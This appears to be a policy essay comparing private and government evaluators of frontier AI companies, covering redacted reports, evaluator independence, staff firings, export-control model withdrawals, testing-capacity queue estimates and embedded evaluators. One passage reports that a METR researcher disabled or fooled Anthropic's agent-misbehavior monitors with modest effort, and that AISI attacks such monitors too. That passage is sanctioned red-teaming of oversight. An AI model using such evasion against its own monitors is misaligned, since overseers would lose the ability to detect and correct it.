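METR seems to face a trade-off between how much it sees and how much of its reasoning readers get. Anthropic had strong rights over the text when METR saw little, but hardly used them. When METR saw a lot, it was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers got few of the reasons. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was allowed to say that text had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry, but outsiders can't check that explanation.

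A regulator could ease the problem by reading the full report, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. No regulator does this for METR's reports on Anthropic, so the public has to decide whether to trust METR's summary without that check.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR staff would probably have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority they have.

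The point about authority is the strongest. The social ties are real, but they are hard to avoid when so few people have the skills, and government inspectors would have many of the same friends. METR's published criticisms are evidence against those ties having made it a mouthpiece. However, ties can affect which questions an evaluator asks and how long it keeps investigating, and a published report won't show that.

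Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers generally grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They rate audits on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher levels requiring the auditor to take less on trust. They put the best current practice at level 1 and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, though at level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. These ratings date from January 2026, before METR's more intensive work at Anthropic.

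### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who know where to look for problems. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

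One of the fired employees, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have good reasons to control how employees share secrets with an outside evaluator. Outsiders can't settle the question from the public statements.

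The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if the company's account is entirely right, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. That hesitation would hinder public and private evaluators equally if neither had a legal right to speak to staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors can take safety complaints directly from plant employees without the plant's approval.

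### The June restriction

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). These were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Both models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

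An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not require licensing. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department removed the models from the market within days of their launch, which no private evaluator could have done. METR published its quick assessment of Mythos 5 on launch day, but Anthropic could have gone ahead whatever METR found. The removal is also some evidence against capture, at least in its simplest form, when a regulator oversees only a few firms, because the department imposed a large cost on one of the richest companies in the industry.

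Independence from the company isn't the only kind of independence that matters. By early November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce acted on test results, what changed in the 19 days before the models returned, or whether the government would treat another company the same way. The government has been less open about its own tests than METR, which could publish its conclusions and describe what was missing even though Anthropic's redactions kept readers from seeing its evidence.

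AISI is also a government body, and it publishes a great deal, including its own mistakes, so government evaluation doesn't have to be secretive. But AISI can't stop a release, and it may find it easier to be open because its findings don't decide anything. The only body in this group with real authority is also the least transparent, but two governments are far too few to show whether authority makes agencies secretive.

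### Four days to test, seven weeks for four models

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from November 10 to 13, and METR had ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AISI published its results on December 1, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched. METR's short summaries came out with Anthropic's documentation when Mythos 5.1 was released.

Longer assessments took months to publish. METR studied the four companies between February 16 and March 16 and published in May, 64 days after the study period ended. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August report appeared 97 and 113 days after the date of the models they covered. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then, so the reviews, though accurate, covered models that were no longer the company's best. Four days after the second review, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

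Developers release new models faster than this. Google DeepMind released four in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). That is about 30 a year. If the government had tested each one for 30 days before release, it would usually have been testing at least two Google models at once. Anthropic launched versions of Mythos in June, September and November, a rate of nearly five a year.

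A single team could easily fall behind. If it tests one model at a time and needs ten business days for each, it can test 26 models a year. Five developers that each released five models a year would send it 25, and under the simple queue model in the economic theory section, the average time from request to result would be a year. At the pace at which Google released models in the fall, that company alone would overload the team.

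Three such teams sharing a queue would do far better. With 25 models a year, a new model would wait about half a day on average for a team. If Google kept up its recent rate and the other four companies released five models each, there would be about 50 models a year, and the average wait would be a little over five days. So a pooled inspectorate could keep up with five companies, but it would need to be several times the size that the number of companies suggests.

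Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that models arrive at random. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released new models within about ten days in November. Competitors have reasons to respond to each other's launches, so the busiest weeks are likely to come close together for both public and private evaluators.

An inspectorate could do less testing by evaluating fewer models in full, since many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model that evaluators have already seen. METR proposes the bigger change of assessing each company at regular intervals and not only when it releases something. Assessing five companies every quarter would mean 20 assessments a year, however many models they launched. It would also cover unreleased models that companies use internally, which a pre-release test can miss for months. But a dangerous model might come out just after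 an assessment, so a regulator would probably still want a quick test before each major release.

### Where access was the limit

Whether an evaluator is public or private seems to matter little when it doesn't need a company's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so AISI and METR have both tested such models without a contract, and the developers could not edit the results. AISI tested several in 2026 and found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

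Evaluators have also done similar work inside companies that gave them access. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehavior, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to evade them this way. AISI has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier companies in the same way. METR and AISI differ in who pays them and whom they answer to, but both needed a company's agreement to do this work.

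Companies also attach conditions when they cooperate. In its report on four companies, METR mostly avoided linking findings to particular companies, and Shlegeris describes the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing developers. This probably helped persuade all four to take part, but METR gave up the kind of comparison the Federal Reserve makes between the largest banks. AISI has run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later.

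The record so far can't show whether public or private evaluators miss more, because that would take a count of false passes, and nobody has the equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks. No evaluator has yet had to fail a model that a developer badly wanted to release, and METR's reviews of company risk reports began only with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The record does show that evaluators can get considerable access to a company through voluntary arrangements, though the company decides how much.

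On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Six people at each of five companies would come to 30, a small number for an industry this rich. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators and compared them to bank supervisors, although bank supervisors don't need the bank's consent to stay.
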